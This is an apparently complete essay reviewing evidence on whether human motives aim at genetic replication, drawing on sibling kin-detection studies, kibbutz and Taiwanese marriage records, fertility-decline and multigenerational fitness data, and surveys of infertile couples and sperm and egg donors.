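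Most people don't try to keep their goals from changing. They expect to grow out of some of them, and often think it would be a bad sign if they didn't. Byrnes compares people with an imaginary machine that plans ahead and wants only to cure cancer. The machine would try to make sure that it kept wanting this, because it would be less likely to find a cure if it stopped. If feelings made people loyal to their goals in the strictest sense, the prospect of their goals changing should worry them too.

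Byrnes thinks Approval Reward explains this as well. If people take pride in wanting what their friends and heroes would admire, they have no special reason to keep wanting any particular thing. When they start to admire different people, or the same people start to admire different things, their goals can change without it feeling like a betrayal. This also makes it hard to tell growing up from the quiet rewriting that ended the violin lessons. The woman who gave up in November may have found a better use for her evenings, or she may have only found an excuse to quit.

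However, people mind losing some goals more than others. A man who wanted to be a musician when he was 20 may not mind at 50 that he gave it up, but most parents would be troubled by the thought that in ten years they might no longer care what happens to their children.

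## Studies of siblings: does family feeling track genes or signs of kinship?

The people most of us would find it hardest to stop loving are usually relatives, who tend to carry copies of our genes, so family feeling is the obvious place to look for evidence that any part of the brain cares about genetic replication. On the whole, people help full siblings more than half-siblings and favour closer relatives in their wills. But they would do this whether their brains responded to shared genes or only to signs that usually accompany them. To find out which, researchers look for cases where only one is present, such as stepbrothers who grew up together and so have signs of kinship without being genetically related.

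### Why the brain has to guess

Nobody can perceive shared genes, so even a mother can be wrong about them. *Human kin detection* (Bressan and Kramer, 2015) describes a woman who turned out not to be the genetic mother of two of her three sons. She had presumably developed from two non-identical twin embryos that fused in the womb, and some of her eggs carried the other twin's genes.

Other people can tell a child who its relatives are, but kinship terms are imprecise ("aunt" covers both a mother's sister and an uncle's wife), and the people using them have their own interests. *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* (Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a mother with two sons by one man and a daughter by another. She is equally related to all three, so selection favours mothers who urge their children to treat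 each other alike. But each son is twice as closely related to his brother as to his half-sister. If he simply trusted what his mother told him, he would help his half-sister more than his own inclusive fitness favours.

A child also couldn't learn from experience which signs of kinship to trust. To discover that living together predicts shared genes, a child would already have to know who shares its genes, as Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) point out in *The architecture of human kin detection*. So they think natural selection must have built some cues into the brain.

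Lieberman and colleagues propose two cues that people use to recognize siblings. The first is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, since a baby she is nursing is almost certainly hers. Only an older child can see this, so a younger one has to rely on the second cue, the number of years the two live together while their parents look after them.

In their model, the brain combines these cues into a "kinship index" for each familiar person, an estimate of how closely that person is related. A high index makes people more willing to help that person and less interested in sex with them. Avoiding sex with relatives matters because the children of two close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene variant. The Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck had proposed in 1891 that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each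 other.

### The 2007 study

Lieberman and colleagues tested the model by giving more than 600 people questionnaires about siblings. To measure altruism, they asked 154 students how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. To measure disgust, they asked people to rate the idea of kissing or having sex with a sibling, or to rank sexual contact with a sibling among other acts. They used only the men's ratings because nearly all the women gave the highest possible score. To measure moral opposition, they had 186 people rank 19 acts, from speeding to rape, by how wrong they were. Two of the acts were consensual sex and marriage between a brother and sister the participants didn't know.

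The table gives the correlation between years together and each outcome. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Had not seen their mother care for the newborn sibling | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated (men) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

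People who had seen their mother caring for a sibling were generous to that sibling however long the two had lived together. People who hadn't seen this became as generous only after about 14 to 18 years of living together.

Only older siblings can have both cues. In 128 pairs, seeing maternal care had a correlation of 0.32 with altruism towards the younger sibling, which fell to 0.22 after the researchers controlled for years together. Years together had a correlation of 0.24, which fell to 0.04 after they controlled for maternal care. So years together seem to matter little to someone who has seen maternal care. But seeing maternal care accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in altruism.

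Lieberman and colleagues take the pattern as evidence for a single index. If each cue acted separately on helping and on disgust, extra years together should have increased both even in people who had seen the maternal care. Ordinary fondness doesn't easily explain the pattern either. Living with someone for years often makes people more willing to help that person, but married couples don't normally become disgusted by the idea of sex with each other.

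Years spent with a sibling of the same sex didn't predict moral opposition to incest (the correlation was −0.01, in 30 people), and years together didn't predict how generous people considered themselves in general. Both links should appear if siblings who stay together longer tend to come from stable, traditional families that teach both kindness and strict sexual morals.

### When people know who is related

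The participants also reported whether each sibling was full, half, step or adopted. In populations like this one, these reports are correct at least 95 per cent of the time. A brain that cared about shared genes should use information this accurate.

Sexual feelings toward siblings apparently depended more on growing up together than on believing they were related. Among people with older siblings, years together still predicted all three measures of sexual aversion after the researchers controlled for belief about relatedness (correlations of 0.33, 0.25 and 0.17). Belief predicted none of the measures after they controlled for years together (−0.16, 0.08 and 0.08).

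For altruism, however, belief had a correlation of 0.29 after controlling for years together, while years together had a correlation of only 0.12 after controlling for belief, which could be due to chance. So the paper's general statement that years together predicted the outcomes better than belief is true of sexual aversion, but not of helping an older sibling.

Cue and knowledge conflict most clearly in people with older step or adoptive siblings. The longer they had lived with the sibling, the more altruistic they were toward the sibling (a correlation of 0.38, in 22 pairs), and the more disgusted the men were by the idea of sex with a stepsister or adoptive sister (0.47, in 16 pairs). We would expect this if the cue works even on people who know it is misleading. But with so few pairs, the true correlations could be anywhere from about zero to 0.7.

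The measure of maternal care is also flawed, because it partly measures belief about genes. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they had seen their mother care for the sibling as a newborn. They assumed this of participants who had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and were certain that they shared a biological mother. Lieberman and colleagues reply that the combined measure predicted altruism better than either part did. That suggests that belief in a shared mother isn't enough, but it could still be necessary. A better test would use adopted children who watched their adoptive mother care for a new baby, since they would have seen maternal care but know that the baby wasn't their genetic sibling.

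### Two kinds of half-sibling

Sznycer and colleagues, including Lieberman, looked for the same pattern of altruism in six samples totaling about 800 people. Two samples came from California and one each from Hawaii, Belgium and Argentina. The sixth came from a village on the Caribbean island of Dominica where most people grow their own food and about a fifth of families include children by different fathers.

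Among people without the maternal cue, years together correlated with altruism at between 0.35 and 0.63 in five samples. In Argentina, where the researchers used a single question about helping, the correlation was 0.19 and could have been chance. Among people with the cue, years together never reliably predicted altruism. One of the Californian samples has the same age range and average age as the students in the 2007 altruism study, so it may not be independent of that study. But the other samples support the original result. As in 2007, people's stated relatedness to a sibling predicted altruism separately from the cues.

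Sznycer and colleagues also compared different kinds of younger sibling, which separates signs of kinship from genes more clearly than the correlations do. In this table, zero is the average altruism score in each pair of samples.

| Younger sibling | Relatedness | Altruism (California and Belgium) | Altruism (California and Hawaii) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Half, same mother | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
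| Half, same father | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.49 |
| Step | 0 | −0.56 | −0.67 |

Maternal and paternal half-siblings are equally closely related to a person. Yet people treated maternal half-siblings like full siblings and paternal half-siblings like stepsiblings, even though they knew how each was related to them. Nearly all of them had seen their mother care for her other children as newborns, but none had seen her care for their father's children by other women. Seeing their father care for a newborn made no detectable difference.

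The groups of half-siblings were small, with 15 to 32 pairs in each, but the difference between the two kinds was statistically reliable in both sets of samples. There may be other reasons for the difference. A father's child by another woman often lives elsewhere, and some people may resent the new family, but neither reason involves genes.

All these results are correlations, and most rely on self-reports. People can offer a kidney on a questionnaire without having to donate one, and in one of the Californian samples the average willingness was 5.5 out of 6. Physical measurements help a little. In a 2014 study, De Smet and colleagues recorded facial muscle activity in Belgian women as they imagined sexual acts with their brothers. The women showed more disgust the longer they had lived with an older brother.

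Researchers can't swap human babies, but they have swapped Belding's ground squirrel pups. Unrelated squirrels raised together were as peaceful towards each other as siblings raised together. Sisters raised apart were also less aggressive towards each other than unrelated females were, apparently because they could smell the resemblance. So in these squirrels, growing up together can produce family behaviour without shared genes, but it isn't the only cue.

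### Unrelated children who grow up together

Child-rearing in two societies came close to this experiment. In most Israeli kibbutzim, which are collective rural communities, children used to live day and night with others their own age and see their parents for only two to four hours each afternoon. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people from kibbutzim. Only 14 were between members of the same childhood group, and none of those couples had lived in the same group throughout their first six years.

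Marriage records are a poor measure of attraction, according to Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, though many writers treat the kibbutz records as proof that Westermarck was right. Young people from kibbutzim met many other possible partners in the army, and several early observers reported strong disapproval of romance within the group. Hartung reanalysed the marriage figures in 1985 and found them close to what chance would produce, given the other partners available.

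Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up this way. More than half recalled moderate or strong attraction to at least one member of their group, and only two reported aversion. This is evidence against a general aversion, but growing up together could still have reduced attraction. The interviewees had about six peers of the opposite sex on average, and someone attracted to one of them may still have found the group less attractive than other people. The study can't settle this because it had no comparison group.

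A 2012 survey of 49 people by Lieberman and Lobel doesn't settle the question either. Men were less attracted to women they had lived with for longer, but women were *more* attracted to such men. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, points out that participants rated sex between siblings 3.8 on average and sex between classmates 8.9, on a scale from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong). They had spent more time with their classmates than with their siblings, so time together can't explain the difference. The maternal cue might explain some of it, but Shor thinks children in the kibbutzim rarely saw their mothers caring for a baby. He gives more weight to the ordinary incest taboo, which depends on knowing who counts as a sibling.

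The evidence from Taiwan is better. Some families there adopted a young girl and brought her up with the son she would later marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared these "minor" marriages with "major" ones, in which the couple first met on their wedding day. Among more than 14,000 marriages, the major ones produced 25 per cent more children, and the minor ones were two and a half times as likely to end in divorce. The younger the girl was when she was adopted, the fewer children she had.

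Critics reply that families often treated the adopted girls harshly, and that neighbours looked down on minor marriages. Either could make these marriages unhappy even if childhood closeness had no effect. The effect of age at adoption is harder to explain this way, although girls who arrived earlier also had more years of harsh treatment. "Aversion" is probably too strong a word, since minor marriages still produced more than four children on average.

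If Wolf is even partly right, a cue of kinship lowered the Taiwanese couples' fitness. Their families knew that the bride and groom weren't related and wanted them to have children, and the couple had no genetic reason to avoid each other. Yet these couples had about a fifth fewer children than couples who had met as strangers.

### Doubtful fathers and adoptive parents

Belief about genes seems to matter more to fathers. Seeing the birth doesn't show a man that the child is his, and Sznycer and colleagues cite research in which men invested less in a child when they suspected it wasn't theirs. In a 2006 survey of 67 studies, the anthropologist Kermyt Anderson found that typically about 30 per cent of men who doubted their paternity were not the father, compared with 1.7 per cent of men who were confident. So most of the doubters were the genetic fathers, and a father who withdraws from his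 own child because of such a doubt harms his inclusive fitness.

Bressan and Kramer report that fathers feel closer to children who look like them, and that both men and women are more willing to adopt a child who resembles them. Experimenters can create such a resemblance by digitally blending a little of the participant's face into a photograph. This resemblance doesn't come from shared genes, and the participant may not notice it.

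The effect of doubt about paternity is still the best evidence in this area that people care about genetic parenthood itself. But a man who thinks another man fathered his child usually also thinks his partner deceived him. An adoptive father knows the child doesn't carry his genes, but nobody has deceived him. In a 2007 study of American families with a child in the first year of school, the sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell found that adoptive couples invested at least as much in their children as couples with genetic children did.

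Adoptive parents are not a random sample, because agencies screen them and they have usually gone to a lot of trouble to get a child. Their devotion shows that some people can love a child fully without a genetic link, but not that everyone could. It also shows that knowing a child doesn't carry their genes isn't enough by itself to make parents withdraw. Some people may still want a genetic link for its own sake, which surveys of prospective parents can test more directly.

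### An estimate is not a goal

The kinship index could seem to contradict the claim that brains don't care about genes. If Lieberman and colleagues are right, the brain contains a number that evolved to match relatedness. In that sense, family feeling does track genes, usually well enough to be useful.

A fuel gauge tracks petrol in the same sense. But a driver who finds out that the gauge is stuck stops trusting it, because the driver cares about the petrol. The evidence on stepsiblings and Taiwanese couples suggests that people can't do this with sexual feelings. The cue keeps them reluctant even when they know that the other person isn't a relative.

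The evidence on helping is less clear, because belief about relatedness affects helping separately from the cues. People may care whether someone is *really* their brother. They may also have learned that they owe more to a full brother than to a stepbrother, and feel guilty if they don't act accordingly. The questionnaires can't distinguish between these motives, and what a person means by "really my brother" need not involve genes.

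Even a perfect estimate of relatedness would supply only one part of Hamilton's rule. To spread her genes, a woman would also need to care how many extra children her help allows a relative to have. If she did, she would lose interest in a brother who had a vasectomy, unless he was useful to her in some other way. Burnstein and colleagues found in 1994 that people tend to favour younger relatives when they imagine a life-or-death rescue, but youth is only a cue to how many children someone may still have, and there are other reasons to save the young first. When people consider giving a brother a kidney, they presumably want him to live, whether or not he plans to have children.

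## Population records: what people do once they can limit births

The richest populations in history have had fewer children, although people who wanted as many descendants as possible would use wealth and medicine to have more.

Demographers measure this with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. A rich country needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace its population without immigration. In 2025 the rate was 1.14 in Japan, according to Xinhua's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*, and 1.26 in Canada, according to Alberga's *StatCan says fertility rate remains at the all-time low* (2026). In 2023 Israel was the only one of the OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries with a rate above 2.1, the economist Claudia Goldin notes in *The Downside of Fertility* (2025). Fertility is falling in poorer countries too.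 The world average has dropped from about 4 to 2.2 in five decades, according to PRB's *Beyond the Headlines*. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity has probably now dropped below replacement, though the UN's central projection puts that two decades away, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026).

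Wealthier people used to have more children. Ohler (2026), in *Selection and evolutionary growth in pre-industrial Germany*, used church records of about 10,000 couples in two small German principalities. High-status couples had one or two more surviving children than low-status ones, mostly because the wives had married younger. In modern societies, this link between status and family size has weakened or reversed.

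Part of the fall in births makes sense because parents used to lose so many children. Goldin estimates that white American women had 4.55 children each around 1870, of whom 3.41 lived to the age of five. By 1935 they had 2.12, and nearly all survived. Births per woman therefore fell by 2.4, but surviving children fell by only about 1.4. Still, a parent who wanted as many descendants as possible would have had no reason to have fewer babies because more of them survived.

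Modern contraceptives can't be the whole explanation either, because American birth rates fell substantially in the nineteenth century without them. Couples also had to want fewer children.

### Counting children to study minds

In the 1980s, researchers often called Darwinian anthropologists asked whether human customs helped people to reproduce. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested that a species' varied social systems might all follow from one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Crook and Crook counted the children of Tibetans in polyandrous marriages, in which a woman has several husbands, and concluded that the custom promoted fitness in some conditions. Paul Turke argued that such studies could reveal how far human consciousness works as a general fitness maximiser, by letting people imagine different social situations and choose between them.

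These researchers didn't think people consciously try to spread their genes. Alexander (1990), one of the best known of them, wrote that people may actually pursue status or reputation and vehemently deny that reproduction is their goal. The disagreement was over whether something in the mind still steers behaviour towards fitness, even in conditions our ancestors never met.

The anthropologist Donald Symons thought not. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), he compares Dunbar's rule to a chess program that contains only the instruction "win". He also argues that counting children is a poor way to study the mind. People who step out of the way of trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but nobody would study eyesight by comparing their family sizes. Counting children can even give the wrong answer. Fever may have evolved to fight infection, yet people with high fevers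 could easily have fewer children than people who never caught the infection.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, agree with Symons. They argue that if behaviour still serves fitness, it does so because present conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter to people's inherited mechanisms. On this view, low fertility isn't surprising where people have salaries and contraceptives.

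Symons offers birth rates as evidence for his side. He says most people in industrial societies consciously choose to have many fewer children than they know they could. They know this because they can see couples of ordinary means with very large families, yet they don't follow those couples' example.

Turke's explanation for small families gave fitness a larger role. He suggested that modern life reduces contact between relatives, so couples can expect less help raising children. Symons complains that his opponents tend to look for a hidden benefit whenever behaviour seems bad for fitness. His worry is fair, but a hidden benefit can be a reasonable hypothesis if someone tests it.

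His criticism of counting children also limits what he can conclude from low birth rates. If the number of children people have reveals little about how their minds work, he can't use low birth rates to identify the mechanism that produces them. They can still be evidence against one particular mechanism, a mental rule that succeeds in maximising descendants under modern conditions.

### Fewer children, or fewer descendants?

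The most obvious hidden benefit of small families would be more descendants in the end. This is the *adaptive* account. Parents with two children can spend more on each, so the children grow up richer, and their own children and grandchildren may survive, marry and reproduce more successfully.

This is possible, but the benefit has to be large. A couple with four children, each of whom has two, ends up with eight grandchildren. A couple with two children will have more grandchildren than that only if those two average more than four children each. The advantage could instead build up over several generations, so researchers need long family records to test it.

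The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed a *maladaptive* account. He thinks selection gave people a drive to seek wealth and status, in whatever form their culture recognises, and to have fewer children when more would get in the way. For most of human history this helped people leave more descendants, because the children of successful people were more likely to survive and have children themselves.

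Modern labour markets have given people much more scope to compete for wealth and status, and nearly all children now survive whether their parents are rich or not. So parents keep investing in education and income long after the investment has stopped producing extra grandchildren. The models of evolved reward would lead us to expect this kind of drive, in which people pursue a means to fitness for its own sake.

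Both accounts predict that children from small families will do better at school and at work. They differ on whether those children will leave more descendants.

### Four generations in Uppsala

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this with Swedish records in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They began with a group of 13,672 people born in the Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They had information about these people's parents and used a national register to find all the group's biological descendants born by the end of 2009.

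The people from small families did better on every measure of success in society that the researchers used. The table gives the differences, in standard deviations, after adjustment for things such as birthweight and the mother's age.

| Outcome for people born 1915–1929 | Advantage of coming from a family of one or two children instead of seven or more | Advantage of having high-status parents instead of unskilled manual workers |
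|---|---|---|
| School marks | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Entering university | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| Family income | 0.21 | 0.77 |

An advantage of 0.33 would move an average pupil from ahead of 50 per cent of the class to ahead of about 63 per cent. Small families helped most when the parents had high status. Most of the advantages were still detectable in the next two generations, though they shrank. Parental family size explained 2 per cent of the variation in education among the people in the table, but only 0.3 per cent among their grandchildren.

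Goodman and colleagues estimated fitness by predicting how many more children each living descendant would have, given that person's age, sex and existing children, and multiplying this by relatedness. A simple count of descendants wouldn't have worked, because in 2009 some were still children and others were too old to have more. A granddaughter expected to have 1.2 more children would add 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.3 to her grandmother's fitness, and a great-grandson expected to have 1.9 would add 1.9 × 0.125, or about 0.24. The grandmother's fitness was the sum over all her living descendants.

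People with more children had higher fitness by this measure. The relationship was nearly linear and didn't level off even among those with the largest families. The number of children that maximized fitness was therefore far above their average of 1.7.

Growing up in a large family didn't reduce fitness either. People from families with seven or more children had slightly higher estimated fitness (by 0.12 standard deviations) than those from families with one or two, although more of them had died young. Children from richer homes had more children themselves, but this advantage disappeared by the next generation.

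This is strong evidence against the adaptive account, at least for modern Sweden. But Sweden's welfare state may protect poor families so well that wealth makes little difference to reproduction. Wealth might also matter mainly in rare disasters, such as famines, which a record covering a century of Swedish peace would not include.

Having many siblings might reduce how many children people go on to have, and comparisons between families could miss this if people from large families also inherit a liking for large families. But for two children to produce as many grandchildren as four, the extra siblings would have to halve the number of children each person had. The inherited liking would then have to double that number to hide the effect. Even the higher estimates of how strongly people inherit their fertility are too low for this.

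Finally, the study counted only direct descendants, whereas inclusive fitness also counts help to relatives. A childless aunt might pay her nephew's university fees, for example. But by Hamilton's rule, having one fewer child increases her inclusive fitness only if her help enables her sister to have more than two extra children. Her sister is probably having a small family too, and help with university fees is more likely to improve the nephew's income than to lead her sister to have another child.

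### New Mexico and older families

Kaplan and colleagues had already found much the same thing among men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in 1995. The number of grandchildren rose almost linearly with the number of children, and men who grew up in small families didn't have higher fitness than men who grew up in large ones. Goodman and colleagues point out that this study included only men, didn't sample them at random, and followed their families for less time. But it is reassuring that the results were similar in two such different places.

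Some multigenerational research contradicts this. Ohler cites Galor and Klemp (2019) and Hu (2025) as finding that medium-sized families had a long-run advantage. Galor and Klemp studied early settlers in Quebec, who had neither modern medicine nor a welfare state. In those conditions, an extra child could plausibly reduce the chance that the others survived or married well.

These findings fit Kaplan's account quite well. His account requires that wealth and well-equipped children once helped people reproduce, but have since become much less useful for it. If having a small family had never helped people leave more descendants, it would be harder to explain why selection gave them a drive to limit their families for the sake of status.

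### People can want more children than they have

People may still want descendants even though births have fallen. Goldin thinks much of the decline comes from a mismatch between men and women. In her model, every woman gets the same value from having a child, but a woman with a good job loses her higher wage if the father doesn't do his share, and she can't be sure beforehand whether he will. If few men are dependable, some women with careers will have no children and others will wait, sometimes until it is too late. Births can therefore fall without any change in how much women want children.

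Housing and education costs have a similar effect. Someone who can't afford a bigger flat may stop at one child while still longing for a second.

People may also have fewer descendants than they want because of false beliefs. A couple might want many great-grandchildren and think the best way to get them is to have only two children and send both to university. This was a reasonable guess before anyone had traced families over several generations. A woman who delays having children may overestimate how long she will be able to conceive.

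But constraints explain less than they seem to. A salary discourages a woman from having a child only because she wants the salary, or what it buys, for some reason besides having more children. If she wanted descendants above everything else, she would accept a worse job and a smaller flat, as couples with ordinary means and large families often do. A man who felt that way could donate sperm. False beliefs about university also don't explain the choices of people who say they have stopped having children because they want more sleep.

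Low fertility is good evidence that most people have no overriding wish for as many descendants as possible. They may still have a strong wish for children that competes with other things they want.

Having few children is also compatible with a limited wish for genetic replication. Most human goals have a limit, though people tend to assume that anyone who cared about spreading their genes would want as many copies as possible. Someone might want to pass on their genes for its own sake and be entirely satisfied with two children. Birth records can't be used to distinguish this person from one who wanted two children to love and never thought about genes, because both stop at two.

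### Is selection now favouring a wish for children?

For most of human history, people didn't have to want children much to have them. They wanted sex, which led to babies, and affection was much of the reason they cared for those babies. Contraception lets people have sex without having babies, so how many children they have now depends much more on how many they want. If the desire for children is partly genetic, selection should be making it stronger.

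Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that comes from genetic differences. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, report that the heritability of the number of children people have is usually between 0.2 and 0.4 in modern populations. Twin studies of Danish women estimate that it was close to zero before birth rates fell and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during the decline. Estimates vary more widely, from 0.24 to 0.76, for the number of children people want, expect or consider ideal.

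An inherited disposition to have children is the more common explanation for this pattern. An inherited ability to conceive could produce a similar one, but it probably plays only a small part because, according to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, researchers haven't found evidence of such inheritance in populations without contraception.

Collins and Page use these estimates to forecast future birth rates. Their model relies on the fact that the average child comes from a larger family than the average woman has. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average is two per woman. But three of the four children come from the family of three, so the average child comes from a family of 2.5. In the model, fertility changes every five years by

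Δ*f* = (*h*² / *g*)(*θ* − *f*)

where *f* is the average number of children per woman, *θ* is the average size of the family a child comes from, *h*² is heritability, and *g* is the number of five-year periods in a generation.

Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for random counts, which makes *θ* one more than *f*. With a heritability of 0.3 and six periods per generation, fertility rises by 0.3 ÷ 6 = 0.05 every five years. A country with a rate of 1.6 would return to 2.1 in fifty years. They forecast a world rate of 2.21 at the end of the century, compared with 1.82 in a version of the UN's model without heritability.

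In 2012, Collins and Richards proposed in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* that a recent rise in birth rates in rich countries was the beginning of a broad recovery to above replacement level. So far, birth rates have fallen instead. The European Union's fertility rate is down to 1.34 births per woman, the lowest since its records began in 2001 (The Brussels Times, *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge*, 2026). The American birth rate is also the lowest on record (Mann, *U.S. birth rate drops to record low*, 2026).

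This doesn't show that selection has stopped, because at the model's rate it would have added only about 0.14 children per woman since 2012, and changes in culture or housing could easily outweigh that. But fertility in the United States and Europe has been below replacement since the mid-1970s, and over fifty years selection should have added half a child per woman. Either selection is weaker than Collins and Page assume, or other influences have offset its effect. They accept that cultural changes could make the recovery slower than they forecast.

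One weakness in the forecast is that children often don't live as their parents did. Suppose women in a religious community have three children each, of whom 1.5 on average are daughters, but only 60 per cent of the daughters stay and have equally large families. Each woman is then replaced by 0.9 women like her, so the community shrinks despite its high birth rate. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports that people have only about 4 per cent more children for each additional sibling they have.

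New lifestyles can also keep drawing people away from large families. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by Kolk and colleagues in which low fertility eventually disappears unless new lifestyles that promote small families keep emerging. Such lifestyles have emerged often in recent times, and it isn't obvious why that would stop.

Even if selection raises birth rates, it may not do so by strengthening the wish for children. Collins and Page list conscientiousness and the ability to attract a partner among the traits that could affect how many children people have. People who are careless with contraception also tend to have more children, which spreads their genes whether or not they planned the births.

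If the wish for children gets stronger, people's final goals will have moved closer to what selection favours. But selection would favour a wish to pass on one's genes over an ordinary love of babies only when the two lead to different choices, for example if people who love babies adopt instead of having their own. As long as most people who want a baby have their own, a love of babies spreads genes about as well as that wish would, even in people who don't know what a gene is.

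## Does anyone want genetic replication as such?

Usually, a child both carries its parents' genes and gives them someone to love, but fertility treatment can separate the two. A couple may have to choose between a child who is genetically theirs and one from donated eggs or sperm, and a man who donates sperm can have genetic children he will never meet. Researchers have asked people in both situations what they want and why.

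### Infertile couples

Hendriks, Peeraer and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of genetic parenthood for infertile men and women*, surveyed 104 women and 91 men who had just had their first appointment at one of two Belgian fertility clinics. Ninety-eight per cent preferred a child who was genetically their own, and 30 per cent of the women and 42 per cent of the men wanted only such a child.

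The questionnaire listed 30 reasons for this preference. The researchers grouped them into 11 kinds and scored each from 0 (not important) to 10 (of the utmost importance). The table gives some of the averages.

| Reason for wanting a genetically related child | Average importance |
|---|---|
| To experience a natural process, such as conceiving through sex | 6.1 |
| To avoid legal doubts and interference from the genetic parents | 4.4 |
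| To protect the relationship with a partner | 4.3 |
| To "procreate my genes" | 3.5 |
| To bond with the child | 3.5 |
| To avoid social stigma | 1.0 |

An answer of "slightly important" scored 3.3, so passing on genes was a fairly minor reason. The score also reflects more than a wish for genetic replication, because it averages answers to five statements. One was about carrying on "my genes and bloodline", which mixes genes with lineage. The others were about recognising oneself in the child, maintaining an ethnic group, knowing that one is fertile, and expecting a child with one's genes to be valuable to society.

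Both sexes also cared more about having a child who was genetically their partner's than genetically their own. Among the men, 51 per cent wanted only a child with their partner's genes, while 42 per cent wanted only a child with their own. A person who just wanted copies of their own genes would have no direct reason to care whether the child had their partner's. Hendriks and colleagues suggest that people may want to make sure their partner stays committed to the family, or may overestimate how much genetic parenthood matters to their partner. A simpler possibility is that they want a child who comes from both of them.

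Many people seem to want the genetic link as a means to something else. About half of those who answered thought they would need a genetic child to get everything they hoped for from a child's love. They may well be wrong, since earlier research that Hendriks and colleagues cite found that using a donor didn't harm family relationships in the long run. If so, some couples are pursuing a genetic child for something they could have without one.

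*The relative importance of genetic parenthood* (2019) describes a harder test, in which 173 Dutch and Belgian patients with severe infertility chose between imaginary treatments that differed in cost, safety, success rate and whether the child would be genetically theirs. The genetic link had no detectable effect on their choices. The researchers estimated that patients would give it up for a 3.6 per cent lower risk to the child's health, a saving of €3,500, or an 18 per cent higher pregnancy rate. These estimates must be rough, given how little the link mattered. But someone who wanted above all to copy their own genes would not give up the genetic link for any increase in the pregnancy rate, because a pregnancy that didn't pass on their genes would be worth nothing to them.

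So the preference for a genetic child may be nearly universal and still quite weak. It also varies between groups. Hendriks and colleagues cite surveys in which 35 per cent of Swedes and 78 per cent of Canadians thought a genetic tie was important. In *Fertility preservation decision making amongst Australian transgender and non-binary adults*, 34 per cent of 244 people thought so.

The Belgians who said they would accept only a genetic child are the most likely to value the genetic link for itself. But nearly everyone in that survey still expected to have a genetic child, so this was easy to say. They may also have had something other than genes in mind. A father interviewed for *Single fathers' experiences of using egg donation and surrogacy* wanted the child "to be mine", and some of the fathers chose an egg donor who wasn't the surrogate partly to protect their own relationship with the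 child. These fathers seem to have wanted a secure claim to be the parent, which a genetic link happens to provide.

### Sperm and egg donors

Donating sperm or eggs lets a person have genetic offspring without raising them. It should appeal to anyone who wants genetic replication as such, and deter people who want to raise a child of their own.

Flatscher-Thöni, Böttcher and colleagues (2020), in *Worlds apart or two sides of the same coin?*, asked 555 Austrian students whether they would donate eggs or sperm. The women who refused saw their eggs as more personal, as "part of myself" or a foundation of future life, than the women who were willing (5.3 against 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 6). The men showed no such difference. If the women had wanted copies of their genes, those who cared most about their eggs should have been the most eager for them to become children. The physical demands of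 egg donation could explain why many women refuse, but not why those who refused saw their eggs as more personal.

*Are open-identity donors prepared for release of their identity?* found something similar in people who had donated 14 to 17 years earlier. On a 0-to-16 index of how important they thought the genetic link between parent and child was, three quarters of the sperm donors scored below 7 and three quarters of the egg donors scored below 5.

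Still, some donors say they want to pass on their genes. A systematic review of sperm donors, summarised by Flatscher-Thöni and colleagues, found four kinds of motive: helping others, money, genetic fatherhood, and finding out whether one is fertile. Several surveys have asked men to rate or name such motives. *Online sperm donation* (Freeman, Jadva and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 383 men who had registered as donors on a website that connects donors with recipients. The Center for Bioethics and Culture, an advocacy group, cites a survey of 164 donors in *Sperm donation or compensation* (2014), an article critical of paid donation. *Motivational stimuli to donate sperm among non-donor students* covers men who hadn't donated.

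| Men surveyed | Helping others | Money | Passing on genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors registered online (median, 1 to 5) | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Donors in the 164-man survey (share naming the motive) | 78% | 61% | 41% |
| Students who hadn't donated (mean, 1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Austrian male students willing to donate (mean, 1 to 6) | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Passing on genes was the weakest reason for students who had never donated. It mattered much more to men who had sought out recipients on the internet, and the 69 willing Austrians rated it above the other two. According to *A comparison of the characteristics, motivations, preferences and expectations of men*, men who donate online also care more about procreating, and less about payment, than men who go through a sperm bank. So having genetic offspring does seem to be a real attraction for a minority of men.

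It's less clear what attracts these donors. *Psychosocial aspects of identity-release gamete donation* mentions some who want to spread their "good genes", which sounds more like pride in their qualities than a wish for genetic copies. Of the men in the online survey, 41 per cent wanted to meet the child and only 22 per cent definitely didn't. Sex with the recipient was the most popular method of donation, preferred by 44 per cent, but men could prefer it without caring about passing on their genes. The best people to interview would be donors who rate passing on genes very highly, insist on artificial insemination and never want to meet the child.

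### Men with a hundred children

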